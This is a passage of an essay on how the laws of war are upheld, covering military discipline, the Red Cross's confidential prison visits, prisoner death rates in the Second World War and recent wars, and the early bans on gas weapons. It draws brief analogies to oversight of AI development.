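An army has more control over its members than most employers do. It selects recruits, decides who becomes an officer and can expel people for misconduct. A disgraced officer usually can't take his rank to another army, while an AI engineer can often move to a competitor. But whoever controls entry and promotion can also select for obedience. The new judge advocates general owed their posts to a secretary who had made clear what he disliked in their predecessors.

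Shared identity takes longer to build. West Point changed attitudes that part-time training did not, by keeping cadets together for four years, largely apart from civilian life, at roughly three times the cost per cadet of ROTC. Identity restrains people only if restraint is part of it. The Australian special forces had an exceptionally strong shared identity, yet an official inquiry found credible information that some of their members had unlawfully killed prisoners and civilians in Afghanistan.

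A written code can help by settling in advance what members owe to outsiders and to one another. In the US Army's "Warrior Ethos", soldiers promise to put the mission first, never to accept defeat, never to quit and never to leave a fallen comrade. It doesn't mention stopping a comrade who is about to commit a crime. If the Canadian answers apply more widely, adding such a promise might work better than more appeals to report offenders.

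Sanctions give the code some force, even when they are mild. Promotion and the respect of other soldiers affect far more people than courts-martial do. Punishing serious crimes still requires witnesses who will come forward, and prosecutors and judges who can keep their jobs after an unwelcome decision.

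## The Red Cross and other neutral intermediaries

Retaliation, public pressure and discipline all depend on somebody finding out what happened, and an army's prisoners are some of the best witnesses to its conduct. A neutral intermediary can reach them if both sides trust it to stay out of the dispute. Intermediaries' clearest role under the Geneva Conventions is looking after prisoners of war, and most of the evidence about what intermediaries achieve concerns prisoners.

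### From capture to release

Article 17 of the 1949 *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* requires a prisoner to give his captors only his name, rank, date of birth and service number. Article 122 requires each government to open an information bureau when war breaks out and to report every prisoner quickly, along with later transfers, escapes, hospital admissions and deaths. The reports reach the prisoner's own country through the protecting power, if there is one, and through a central agency set up under Article 123 and run by the ICRC. Articles 70 and 71 let the prisoner write home, first on a card soon after he reaches a camp and then in regular letters.

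Article 126 governs camp visits. Besides the right to private interviews, it gives delegates access to places where prisoners work or change trains, and lets them choose which camps to see, how long to stay and how often to return. The captor may reject an individual delegate. According to the *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* (2021), the ICRC was already supervising camps before 1949, and its right to visit everyone detained in connection with a war between states is now customary law. Article 143 of the Fourth Convention allows similar visits to interned civilians. After a visit, delegates report confidentially to the authorities that run the camp.

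Article 109 obliges captors to send seriously wounded and sick prisoners home during the war. Mixed medical commissions, where neutral doctors hold the majority, decide who qualifies. Exchanges of healthy prisoners require a separate agreement, which a neutral government often negotiates. The ICRC can escort the prisoners across the lines if both sides ask.

Each of these tasks also supports one of the other mechanisms:

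| Task | What somebody learns from it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Registering prisoners | A government learns which of its missing soldiers are alive in enemy hands | Reciprocity, because the government knows whom it could lose, and the captor can't easily make a registered man disappear |
| Visiting camps and speaking to prisoners alone | The captor's leaders learn what their guards do when no officer is watching | Discipline |
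| Carrying letters | Families learn that a relative is alive | Reputation, because voters with news of real prisoners are harder to mislead |
| Carrying messages between governments | Each side hears the other's account of an incident | Reciprocity, because fewer accidents look like deliberate breaches |
| Arranging exchanges | Each side sees whether the enemy keeps a small bargain | Reciprocity, because living prisoners have a value |

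An intermediary can help even if it never catches anyone cheating. In the earlier illustration of two states keeping a rule, false alarms occurred in 10% of rounds, so a real violation had to raise an alarm about 21% of the time to deter cheating. If a trusted intermediary clears up most misunderstandings and cuts false alarms to 1% of rounds, a violation has to raise an alarm only about 7% of the time, and restraint should last about ten times as long.

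The historians Wylie and Crossland think intermediaries made a large difference in the Second World War. They credit Swiss diplomats and ICRC delegates with holding Nazi Germany to the prisoners convention until the regime collapsed. Soviet prisoners, whom no delegates protected, died in far greater numbers. But the Western Allies also held many Germans, so the fear of retaliation could explain much of the contrast. The two causes are hard to separate, because the visits were one way each government learned how its captured soldiers were being treated.

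### What the ICRC gives in return

The ICRC has no means of forcing its way into a camp, so it offers captors confidentiality. The ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), its guidelines on responding to violations, sets out the terms. Delegates first raise a violation privately with those responsible. If that fails, the ICRC may approach other governments that have influence and will keep the matter secret. It may then say in public that its dialogue with the captor is going badly, without giving details. It reserves the right to condemn specific violations publicly if all four of these conditions hold:

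- the violations are major, and repeated or likely to be repeated;
- delegates saw them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established them;
- private approaches have failed to stop them;
- publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The captor must keep the reports secret too and may not publish even part of them, which should stop it from quoting only the flattering passages. The ICRC also refuses to testify in court about specific violations or to act as a commission of inquiry. A commander who talks to a delegate therefore has less reason to fear that he is giving evidence against himself.

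In a memorandum on its privilege of non-disclosure, the ICRC argues that confidentiality helps it gain access, keep channels open, change behaviour and protect its staff. Its director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, made a similar case in RFE/RL's *Red Cross Chief Says Seeking Greater Access To Prisoners Of War*, saying the organisation had learned from long experience that quiet diplomacy works best. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check, because the successes are kept confidential too.

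Secrecy also works against the pressure from voters and allies that might restrain a government. A captor can cite the visits as a sign that nothing is wrong, and the ICRC acknowledges in its own guidelines that people may take its silence for approval. Outside evaluators of AI companies face a similar trade-off when they accept secrecy in exchange for access.

### Silence in 1942, 1944 and 2004

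On 14 October 1942 the members of the ICRC met in Geneva to consider a public appeal about the treatment of civilians in the war. The draft referred to deportations in general terms and named neither Germany nor the Jews. Most members had favoured it, but Philipp Etter, a committee member who was also president of Switzerland, and the diplomat Carl Burckhardt spoke against it. The committee dropped the appeal, although its leaders already had credible reports of mass killing.

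The main arguments against an appeal were that it would achieve nothing and might end the ICRC's access to prisoners of war. The second argument had some weight that week, because Germany and Britain had just begun shackling each other's prisoners and the prisoners convention looked fragile. But silence stood to benefit Allied and German soldiers, and it meant not publicly defending Jews, whom the ICRC mostly could not visit anyway. The case for speaking would have been strong under the conditions published in 2005, because the violations were enormous and continuing, the evidence was good, and private approaches had failed. An appeal might not have saved anyone, since Hitler's government had ignored warnings from far more powerful speakers, but it could have alerted some people in occupied countries to what deportation meant. The ICRC now regards its response to the Holocaust as the greatest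 failure in its history.

The visit to Theresienstadt shows how access can go wrong. On 23 June 1944 an ICRC delegate, Maurice Rossel, and two Danish officials toured this ghetto in occupied Czechoslovakia. Over the preceding months the SS had planted gardens, painted houses and deported about 7,500 people to Auschwitz so that the streets would look less crowded. Rossel followed the route his hosts had planned, had no real chance to talk to inmates alone, and wrote a favourable report that described an almost normal provincial town. That autumn the SS sent about 18,000 more inmates to Auschwitz.

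No treaty gave Rossel the right to visit civilians, so he saw what the SS chose to show him. Private interviews, a free choice of buildings and a return visit at short notice would have made the deception much harder. A visit without these safeguards can be worse than no visit, because the captor can then cite a neutral witness to support its account.

In October 2003, ICRC delegates visiting Abu Ghraib found Iraqi detainees held naked in dark, empty cells. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation. Some of the worst abuse in the photographs that later became famous took place in November, after that complaint. In February 2004 the ICRC gave the occupying authorities a long report on detention in Iraq. Somebody leaked it, and the Wall Street Journal published its contents in May, a little over a week after CBS broadcast the photographs. The ICRC said it had not wanted the report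 made public.

The leak is a problem for both sides of the argument. The ICRC discovered the abuse because it had access, and its confidential report was detailed and largely correct. But months of private complaints had not stopped the guards. The American army opened its criminal investigation in January 2004 because a soldier, Joseph Darby, handed over the pictures. Public anger then forced the government to respond at the highest level. Private pressure may have improved conditions elsewhere in Iraq, but at Abu Ghraib it was too slow.

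Confidentiality makes most sense when the ICRC has useful access to lose, and when the captor's leaders don't know what their guards are doing or would rather they stopped. The ICRC seems to accept that confidentiality makes much less sense when the abuse is policy and delegates can't get in. In Myanmar, it stopped visiting prisons at the end of 2005, when the government insisted on having its own people accompany delegates, and in June 2007 it publicly condemned the abuse of detainees and villagers. Speaking out did not prevent the visits from resuming, but they did not resume until 2013.

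### Why the formal bodies stay idle

In principle, protecting powers should be able to do more for prisoners than the ICRC can. A protecting power represents the prisoner's own government and can tell that government what it sees, while the ICRC normally addresses its criticism to the captor. Article 8 requires the whole convention to be applied under the scrutiny of protecting powers. Article 11 lets them call the warring parties to a meeting on neutral ground over disagreements about the rules, and Article 121 requires the captor to send them its findings on suspicious deaths.

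Lawyers usually count only five wars since 1949 in which protecting powers played a part: Suez in 1956, Goa and the Tunisian port of Bizerte in 1961, India and Pakistan in 1971, and the Falklands in 1982. Even some of these arrangements were partial or informal. Governments fail to agree on a neutral state, and they may also worry that appointing one would mean recognising the enemy or admitting that a war exists. The ICRC has become the accepted substitute, so the visits continue, but the prisoner's government no longer receives a direct report.

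The fact-finding commission created by Protocol I got its first case in 2017, after waiting about a quarter of a century, when the OSCE asked for its help. Austria, which held the OSCE's chair, had suggested the commission partly to get it working, according to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Support of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*. An explosion on 23 April had destroyed a patrol vehicle in rebel-held territory near Pryshyb, and Ukrainian prosecutors were treating it as terrorism.

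Cristina Azzarello and Matthieu Niederhauser describe the inquiry in a post on the ICRC's law blog. The investigators examined the site, the wreck and the injuries, and interviewed witnesses. They concluded that the vehicle had probably hit a Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine, laid within the previous few days. Nobody had laid it to hit the monitors, because their patrol was unplanned and the road was not on their usual route. But other vehicles often used the road, so laying an anti-vehicle mine there broke the laws of war whoever the target was.

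The investigation was useful. In under five months, it replaced a suspicion of deliberate attack with a more likely and less inflammatory account, although some evidence had disappeared before the team arrived. It was also politically easy, because it was a forensic study of one blast with no mandate to hold anyone responsible, and only the OSCE received the full report. Azzarello and Niederhauser attribute the commission's long idleness mainly to governments' reluctance to expose violations. They add that the commission has no large organisation behind it and that few people know how it works, which is the only one of these problems that better publicity could fix.

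In December 2015, states rejected a proposed annual meeting on compliance. The meeting would not have conducted investigations, but Russia still opposed it. *Russia Refuses to Report on Compliance With Geneva Conventions* (The Moscow Times, 2015) says opponents of the meeting feared that compliance reports would become as politicised as those of the UN Human Rights Council. *Strengthening compliance with IHL* (Pejic, 2016) names the nine states behind a rival draft: Russia, Belarus, Cuba, India, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria, Tajikistan and Venezuela.

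Nine states out of nearly two hundred could not have won a vote. The conference's statutes allow decisions by simple majority, but it normally decides by consensus, and the supporters did not force a vote. They may have thought that a voluntary meeting would be pointless if the most reluctant governments stayed away. The ICRC's president called the failure to agree on the proposal disappointing. States settled instead for four more years of talks, which also ended without a new forum. Protocol I already allows its members to meet about general problems if a majority agrees. The ICRC noted that no such meeting had taken place by 2017, forty years after states adopted the protocol.

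### Prisoners in Russia and Ukraine

The prisoners convention plainly applies to the war between Russia and Ukraine. ICRC's *Facts and Figures* (2026), a summary by its Ukraine delegation, reports that delegates visited 8,094 prisoners, mainly in Ukraine, from 2022 to the end of 2025. In February 2026 Krähenbühl told RFE/RL that the total had reached 8,400. Ukrainian authorities estimated at the time that Russia held about 7,000 Ukrainian soldiers and Ukraine held nearly 4,000 Russians.

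The first number includes many prisoners who have since gone home in exchanges, so dividing it by the others would be a mistake. The ICRC gives no exact split between the two countries, but the head of its Moscow delegation confirmed in Bernama's *ICRC Visits 8,000 Prisoners Of War In Russia, Ukraine Since 2022* (2026) that most of those visited were Russians. Delegates regularly visit a camp in Lviv, Ukraine, for example. Ukrainians who have returned from Russian captivity describe torture, and Krähenbühl said that Russia was not giving the ICRC the access it wanted. The ICRC's *Russia* (2026) reports that the organization's president was still asking for sustained access when she went to Moscow in July 2026.

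The ICRC gets prisoners' names more easily than it gets access to visit them. By the end of 2025 the two governments' information bureaux had shared data on 20,670 people, mostly prisoners. Delegates had visited only 8,094, so the ICRC knew of at least 12,500 of these people from official lists rather than from a visit. The ICRC and national Red Cross societies had told families what had happened to more than 15,900 people. The ICRC's Moscow delegation counts more than 25,000 personal messages delivered to prisoners and families, and 193,000 missing-person cases still open (ICRC (2026)).

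A list of prisoners can tell a family that a missing relative is alive. Over two to three weeks, data from the Russian bureau confirmed that hundreds of missing Ukrainians were alive in captivity, according to Ukrinform's *In May, ICRC confirms captivity of hundreds of missing Ukrainians*. But captors can also treat this information as something to trade. Tatyana Moskalkova, then Russia's human rights commissioner, said early in the war that prisoners filled in cards by hand to prove they were alive. She described the 500 or so whose cards Russia had passed on as people it was willing to exchange (Interfax-Ukraine's *ICRC receives information on over 500 Ukrainians being held in captivity*). The convention requires captors to report every prisoner, whether or not they want to exchange him.

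In October 2022 the ICRC complained publicly that it could not reach thousands of prisoners, and said it was unable to enter a place of detention by force, as Kyiv Independent's *ICRC condemns lack of access to POWs during Russia's war* reported. Kyiv Independent's *Most Ukrainian POWs haven't seen Red Cross while in Russian captivity* reported that Ukraine's human rights ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, accused ICRC representatives of telling prisoners' families that "both sides" should grant access, when Russia was the side refusing it. His criticism is fair as far as reputation goes, because foreign audiences can't put pressure on the side that refuses access if the intermediary won't name it. By 2026 Krähenbühl was willing to name Russia and thank Ukraine, though he still declined to discuss the reports of torture.

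### Hostages and detainees in Gaza and Israel

Hamas and other armed groups took 251 people into Gaza on 7 October 2023, some of them already dead. The ICRC never visited any of the hostages in captivity. Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees at the same time and had not restored them by the end of 2025, when it held about 9,000 Palestinians on security grounds.

Yet both sides used the ICRC to bring people home. During the truce of November 2023 the armed groups released 105 hostages, and Israel released 240 Palestinian prisoners. On 13 October 2025 Hamas handed over the last 20 living hostages, while Israel freed nearly 2,000 Palestinians. Qatar, Egypt and the United States had negotiated the terms, and the ICRC provided vehicles and staff. Some Israelis complained that it had become a taxi service. The complaint underrates the danger of driving hostages through armed crowds,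 but it is true that the ICRC had been unable to visit the people held captive.

Israeli ministers had linked the ban on prison visits to the treatment of the hostages. But two weeks after the living hostages came home, the defence minister, Israel Katz, barred the ICRC from visiting detainees held as unlawful combatants, citing security. This suggests that the treatment of the hostages was not the only reason for the ban.

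### When captors let delegates in

A treaty right helps because delegates can insist on it instead of negotiating every visit from scratch. But it clearly isn't enough to secure access. Russia and Israel have both joined the 1949 conventions, run fixed prisons under central control, and could have had the same confidentiality that the ICRC offers Ukraine.

In both wars, holding each other's people led to exchanges, because each side got somebody back, but it wasn't enough to secure regular visits on both sides. A visit mainly benefits the prisoner and may embarrass the captor, so the captor needs some further reason to allow one. It may fear for its own soldiers in enemy camps, its leaders may want to know what their guards are doing, or it may depend on foreigners who care how it treats prisoners. That dependence probably explains part of Ukraine's openness, because Ukraine relies on Western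 weapons and money and has kept its camps open without equal access in return. Russia depends much less on governments that would object.

The visit must also do the captor little military harm. A prison camp's location is known, and Article 23 provides for marking it so that aircraft can see it. Hamas kept its hostages in tunnels and private homes, so any delegate who visited them would have learned the locations the Israeli army was trying to find.

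## Wars in which restraint collapsed

In the Second World War, the German army followed most of the 1929 prisoners convention with some enemies and almost none of it with others. In October 1942 Germany and Britain were arguing over the handcuffing of prisoners. By then, most of the Soviet soldiers whom the Germans had captured in 1941 were dead. The German army had the same training and traditions in both cases, so those alone can't explain the difference.

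### How many prisoners died

The figures for Western prisoners are the most certain. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, in *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War*, counts about 8,300 deaths among 231,000 British and American prisoners held by Germany, or 3.6%. Edele (2016), in *Take (No) Prisoners!*, puts the share who died at perhaps 4 to 5%.

Edele puts the death rate among Soviet prisoners in German hands at 43 to 63%. Legion Magazine cites a wider range of figures, from about 36% (at least 1.6 million of 4.5 million prisoners) to 68%. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* reports that two million of the 3.35 million Soviet soldiers Germany captured in 1941 had died by 1 February 1942.

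Soviet records list 2,388,443 German prisoners, of whom 356,687 (15%) died. An older estimate of about 35% still circulates. Edele rejects it because it comes from the 1960s and relies on Soviet propaganda reports and the accounts of returning prisoners. But the 15% leaves out Germans who died or were shot by Soviet soldiers before reaching a camp, and nobody knows how many there were.

In Japanese captivity, 27% of Western prisoners died. Japan taught its soldiers not to surrender, so the Allies held few Japanese prisoners, and its government had little reason to bargain over them.

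| Prisoners and captor | Share who died | Joint ratification of the 1929 convention | Captor's own soldiers in enemy hands | Camp visits | Captor's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and Americans held by Germany | 3.6–5% | Yes | Thousands at first, hundreds of thousands later | Regular | Apply the convention, with exceptions |
| Soviets held by Germany | 43–63% | No | About 9,000 registered in 1941, over two million by the end | Almost none | Treat the rules as not applying |
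| Germans held by the Soviet Union | 15% (older estimate 35%) | No | Millions | None | Take prisoners, though Stalin signalled otherwise in late 1941 |
| Western Allied soldiers held by Japan | 27% | No | Few | Few | Abuse prisoners or tolerate their abuse |

British and American prisoners in Germany had every kind of protection and the other groups had hardly any, so we can't tell from these death rates which protection mattered. The captor's intentions also mattered. On the Eastern Front, prisoners on both sides lacked the protection of a shared treaty or camp visits, yet according to the archival figures, Soviet prisoners died at three to four times the rate of German prisoners. Death rates are also a rough measure of conduct, because a country short of food will feed its prisoners badly even if it wants them to live.

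### Ideology and reciprocity

The threat of retaliation could hardly have protected Soviet prisoners at first. Soviet camps registered only 9,147 Germans in 1941, and Germany captured more than 350 Soviet soldiers for each of them. Germany's leaders also expected to win quickly, and in Morrow's model a side close to victory has the least reason to fear a response.

But the Germans had decided to execute captured Soviet political officers before either side had taken any prisoners. They issued the order on 6 June 1941, sixteen days before the invasion. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention, but on 1 July it issued rules for prisoners that German counter-intelligence later judged to be roughly in line with the Hague rules of 1907.

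Some German officers objected to the policy. Two days after the invasion, Major Hans-Joachim Breyer, the head of the high command's prisoner-of-war department, wrote that Germany would have to apply the convention to Soviet prisoners anyway, as Linenberg (2021) recounts in *Jewish Soldiers, Nazi Captors*. His superiors disagreed. Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence, protested that general international law protected these prisoners whatever their government had signed. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the chief of the high command, replied that such objections came from a chivalrous idea of war, and that this war was "the destruction of an ideology". The Nuremberg judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, quotes his reply.

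The IILJ draft distinguishes between a government that openly rejects a rule and one that has no incentive to keep it. In 1941 Germany fitted both descriptions. It rejected the rules because of its ideology, and it suffered little for doing so at first, partly because the Soviets held few German prisoners.

Ideology alone is a poor guide to whom Germany killed. Germany murdered nearly six million Jews, but it mostly applied the Geneva Convention to the American, British and French Jews it held as prisoners of war. There were more than 60,000 of these prisoners, and most survived, according to Jacques (2021) in *A 'Most Astonishing' Circumstance*. Guards still harassed them, camp commanders often housed them separately, and the Germans sent 80 American Jews to a hard-labour camp at Berga.

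Neither explanation easily accounts for how Germany treated Polish prisoners. Nazi ideology ranked Poles far below the British, and after its defeat Poland could not threaten German prisoners. Even so, only about 7,500 of the 694,000 Polish soldiers captured in 1939 died in captivity, or 1.1%. Most were held only briefly, because Germany released many of them that winter or turned them into civilian labourers. The Jewish soldiers who were released usually died, because the Germans later sent most of them to concentration camps.

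### Prisoners in French uniform

Soldiers of the French army are a closer comparison, because they were all captured by the same enemy in the same campaign and covered by the same treaty. France had surrendered in June 1940 and no longer held any Germans, so fear of retaliation can't explain why most French Jewish prisoners survived. The French government at Vichy was itself persecuting Jews.

West African soldiers were treated much worse. German troops, mostly from the SS, massacred about 3,000 of them on capture. Another 20,000 reached the camps. For the first months, the Germans kept them apart in makeshift quarters and refused visits by delegates of the United States, then the protecting power. One estimate puts their death rate at up to 20% and another at 50%.

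After losing the Spanish Civil War, Spanish Republicans fled to France and joined the French army. Germany's prisoner-of-war department let the Gestapo into the camps to identify them, and the Germans sent 8,000 to 9,000 to concentration camps, where all but about 1,500 died. The ICRC tried to intervene, but neither Vichy nor the Spanish government would support it.

France's membership in the treaty didn't protect everyone in a French uniform. Racial and political hatred can explain the treatment of the Africans and the Spaniards, but it would also lead us to expect that the Jews were treated as badly or worse.

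Jacques argues that German military identity explains the difference between East and West. Officers saw Western soldiers as fellow professionals from countries Germany would have to live with after the war, while Hitler told the army that a communist was no comrade-in-arms. This fits the overall contrast, but the Spaniards were not spared, even though they had also fought in the West as part of a Western army.

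Jacques also doubts that fear of reprisals was decisive, because Hitler was willing to endanger Germans in Soviet captivity. That shows what Hitler would risk in a war he thought was about Germany's survival, but the officials who ran the camps seem to have worried a good deal about reprisals. Breyer kept reminding regional commanders that German prisoners would suffer for any violation.

Linenberg concludes that no single cause is enough. Fear of reprisals mattered, and so did the old-fashioned code of the reserve officers who ran many camps. Breyer seems to have shared this code, because he also tried to protect Soviet prisoners, for whom he had no reprisals to fear, and once let an ICRC delegate into a camp for Soviet prisoners against German policy. But this restraint depended on Hitler never ordering the murder of Western Jewish prisoners. Linenberg thinks the department would have obeyed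 such an order, as it did with the Spaniards.

In October 1944 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, completed his takeover of the prisoner-of-war organisation, yet conditions for Jewish prisoners from the Western armies mostly did not get worse. British intelligence had predicted this in July, reasoning that guards who expected to lose the war would gain nothing by mistreating prisoners. Himmler's appointee, the SS general Gottlob Berger, later claimed to have disobeyed Hitler's orders to shoot prisoners, though he had a motive to say so because he faced trial by the victors. Fear of trial may well have restrained some Germans at that stage, but it did not restrain the Japanese officers at Fukuoka who beheaded American airmen after hearing that Japan had surrendered.

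So Germany's leaders first chose which enemies the rules covered, and the usual mechanisms worked only for prisoners they had not excluded.

### The Red Army in the winter of 1941–42

Soviet soldiers killed prisoners from the start of the war, although their government's formal policy was to take them. Edele explains the killing partly by what historians call the captor's dilemma, a conflict between the army's interests and the soldier's. The army gains labour and information from a prisoner, but the soldier who accepts the surrender risks a trick and then has to guard and feed the prisoner. Senior officers tried to stop the killing. In July 1941 the propaganda chief of one corps warned that killing prisoners would only make German soldiers fight harder.

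Stalin then undercut these orders. On 6 November he said that the Germans wanted a war of extermination and would get one. Zhukov, the general commanding the defence of Moscow, told his subordinates that Stalin had never meant to include soldiers who surrendered, but some political officers presented the speech to their troops as an order to take no prisoners.

In the first month of the war, while the Red Army was retreating in chaos, its reception points registered an average of 48 German prisoners a day, and in late August they registered 108. From 2 October to 1 January the average fell to 27, although the Red Army went on the attack outside Moscow in December. Edele sees this drop as an effect of Stalin's speech. The speech is probably part of the cause, but the period begins five weeks before it and includes a long retreat, so the figures can't isolate its effect.

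In February 1942 Stalin reversed himself and announced that the Red Army spared soldiers who surrendered. He had accepted the argument that men who expect to be shot will fight to the end, though Germany had done nothing to earn the change. From the spring of 1942 Germany also made more effort to keep its Soviet prisoners alive, because it needed workers. Conditions stayed terrible, and many more died. In both cases killing declined because it had begun to harm the side doing it, without a shared treaty, foreign pressure or inspection.

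### War between unequal sides: Gaza

Some wars are so unequal that the weaker side could never retaliate in kind. In October 2023, Hamas and other armed groups killed close to 1,200 people in Israel and took hostages. *War Unbound* (Hathaway, 2024) reports that by March 2024 Israel's response had killed more than 30,000 people in Gaza, an estimated two-thirds of them women and children, and driven some two million from their homes. By the truce of October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 dead.

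Hamas can murder and kidnap civilians, but it can't do to Israeli cities what the Israeli air force did to Gaza. Israel therefore had little to lose if both sides broke the law, and Hamas had already shown that it would not hold back even if Israel did. Hamas would lose quickly if it fought in the open. Israel says that Hamas hides in and under hospitals and schools, and Hathaway suggests that it may do so because the law protects such buildings. If so, the law shields the weaker side's fighters, which gives the stronger side a motive to narrow the protection.

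Israel still says it follows the law. Under Protocol I, which Israel has not joined, armies must judge proportionality attack by attack. An Israeli government spokesman, Eylon Levy, told the BBC that the advantage to consider was the destruction of Hamas. Hathaway objects that almost any strike looks proportionate when its commander weighs the civilian harm against the aim of the whole war. She also criticises the United States and Israel for treating any site with some military use as a lawful target without counting the long-term loss of civilian services such as water or hospital care.

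Discipline did not secure restraint either. In December 2023 Israeli soldiers shot three men who were waving a white flag and turned out to be Israeli hostages. They were the people the army most wanted to save, so the case suggests that a sign of surrender gave very little protection to anyone. Neither side let the ICRC visit the people it held.

### War against rebels: Syria

In a civil war, the government usually regards its opponents as criminals and can prosecute them just for fighting. A rebel who spares prisoners and civilians may still face execution or a long sentence for treason, so he has less legal incentive for restraint than a soldier in a war between states.

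The Syrian government called the rebels terrorists. A 2012 counter-terrorism law in effect made it a crime to give them medical help, which broke the oldest promise in the Geneva system, that the wounded are neutral. The government also used poison gas, and in 2018 a UN report found that its forces, with Russian military support, had attacked hospitals, schools and markets.

Syria's rebels had no air force and no single command that could offer the government mutual restraint. The government's main ally did not object to its methods and blocked a referral to the International Criminal Court. Syrian officers were committing the violations under orders, so better discipline would have made things worse.

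Other civil wars have gone differently. In El Salvador, the FMLN had reasons to seek legitimacy. Syria's government wanted to keep power, and it had a patron willing to help it do so by these methods.

### Whether compliance is getting worse

Much of what protected Western prisoners in the Second World War is also present in the war in Ukraine. Both states have joined the Geneva Conventions, each holds the other's soldiers, and each can retaliate. Yet Hathaway describes summary executions, disappearances and torture by Russian forces in Bucha and elsewhere, and bombing that damaged 77% of the medical facilities in Mariupol. Most of these victims were civilians, and the rules on treatment of civilians already had the worst compliance of any part of the law in Morrow and Jo's data. The two armies have continued to exchange prisoners throughout the war.

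In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. After the paramilitaries captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025, they killed large numbers of civilians.

In November 2026 the ICRC counted more than 130 armed conflicts (*More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war*, 2026), but the number of wars does not show how armies behave in them.

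Hathaway argues that the law is breaking down and that wars since the September 2001 attacks have eroded the protection of civilians. A sceptic could reply that violations were always common and that phones and satellites now reveal more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders once learned of one violation in five and now learn of three in five. Known violations would triple even if armies behaved as before.

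Some historical evidence supports the sceptic. The Second World War killed more than 30 million civilians. In nearly every pair of enemies that Morrow and Jo studied, at least one side broke the rules on civilians. Since 1945, wars between states have become rarer and conflicts involving non-state groups more common, so average compliance could fall even if conduct in each kind of war stayed the same.

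Hathaway's case is more convincing on the changes in what governments openly defend, which better cameras can't explain. When a government argues that an entire war aim can justify a single strike, or that an enemy's economy is a military target, it is trying to change the rule as well as excuse a breach. Still, the law protecting civilians may have weakened since 2001 and remain stronger than it was in 1945. The Hague rules in force in the 1940s forbade attacks on undefended towns, but no treaty yet required an army to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Hathaway thinks that even a weakened law puts continuous pressure on armies to limit civilian deaths and let aid through. Nobody has scored recent wars as Morrow and Jo scored the older ones, so the overall trend in conduct is unknown.

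Many governments are worried enough to make new promises. On 7 December 2026, a conference in Jordan adopted, on behalf of 133 states, the *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026), which the ICRC published. The states belonged to an initiative that Jordan, Brazil, China, France, Kazakhstan and South Africa had launched with the ICRC in 2024, and which had gained 15 members since August. The declaration calls the human cost of current wars "intolerable", as Reuters reported in *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war* (2026). *World leaders call for stronger commitment to international humanitarian law*, from Ammon News, reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned the conference of grave violations and widespread impunity.

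Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026) reports that states promised to review and adjust their support for warring parties based on how well those parties comply with the laws of war, and to do so consistently in all conflicts. They also promised to support independent investigations and to keep military uses of AI under human control. The declaration describes the central problem as implementing legal protections that already exist.

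The promise about support is the most useful of these, because it concerns something violators need. Prorok and Appel's results suggest that pressure from partners can restrain a government that depends on them. France and China both export weapons, so they could lose money and influence by keeping the promise. But the promise is political, so a state that keeps arming a violator would face embarrassment at most. Roughly sixty parties to the Geneva Conventions have not joined the initiative.

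### When all four mechanisms fail

Most of the failures in these wars were partial. Soviet prisoners in the winter of 1941–42 had almost nothing to protect them, because all of these conditions held at once:

- The captor expected to win before the enemy could retaliate, or did not care what happened to its own people in enemy hands.
- Its leaders had decided that the rules did not cover this enemy, so obedient soldiers carried out the violations.
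- The governments and people it depended on approved, looked away or had nothing to withdraw.
- It could keep delegates and other independent witnesses out.

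## Bans on gas and germ weapons that had no inspectors

The rules on chemical and biological weapons have the best compliance record in the IILJ draft, although they had no inspectors for most of the twentieth century.

In the wars that Morrow and Jo studied, though, compliance meant not using these weapons, and governments could still build them. A ban on development requires governments to give up work they could do secretly in peacetime. A norm limiting the development of advanced AI would be this kind of rule.

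| Agreement | What it bans | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration, 1899 | Projectiles whose sole purpose is to spread harmful gas | Nobody |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using gas or germ weapons in war | Nobody |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons | Nobody, though members can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | International inspectors |

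### The chlorine attack at Ypres

Germany's first gas weapons in the First World War were artillery shells filled with irritants. Germany fired them at the British in October 1914 and the Russians in January 1915, with little effect, and then looked for other ways to deliver gas, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened about 6,000 cylinders along 7 kilometres of front. The wind carried some 150 tonnes of chlorine towards the Allied trenches, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

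Germany could argue that it had kept to the declaration of 1899 because a cylinder is not a projectile. The historian Marion Dorsey, quoted by History News Network, agrees that the attack was technically not a violation but thinks it plainly broke the spirit of the ban. German writers later added that chlorine was not "poison", which a separate Hague rule prohibited, and that France had used gas first. The claim about France conflicts with the other defences, because justifying the attack as a reprisal means admitting that it would otherwise have been unlawful.

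Historians have found no document that explains Germany's decision to use gas, and most of the legal arguments date from after the attack, so the loophole was probably more an excuse than a cause. But it let Germany dispute that it had broken the rule. Britain released chlorine that September, and the Allies eventually defended their own use of gas as a reprisal. By 1918 all the main armies were using it, and each side could claim that the other had destroyed the rule. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, according to History News Network's *When chemical weapons killed 90,000*.

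### A promise not to use gas first

The Geneva Protocol closed the loophole by banning the use of poisonous gas however an army delivered it, and it also banned germ weapons. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025) point out in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the Protocol contained nothing on research, production, stockpiles or verification. It applied only between members, and many governments reserved the right to respond in kind if an enemy used gas first, so in practice it was little more than a promise not to use these weapons first.

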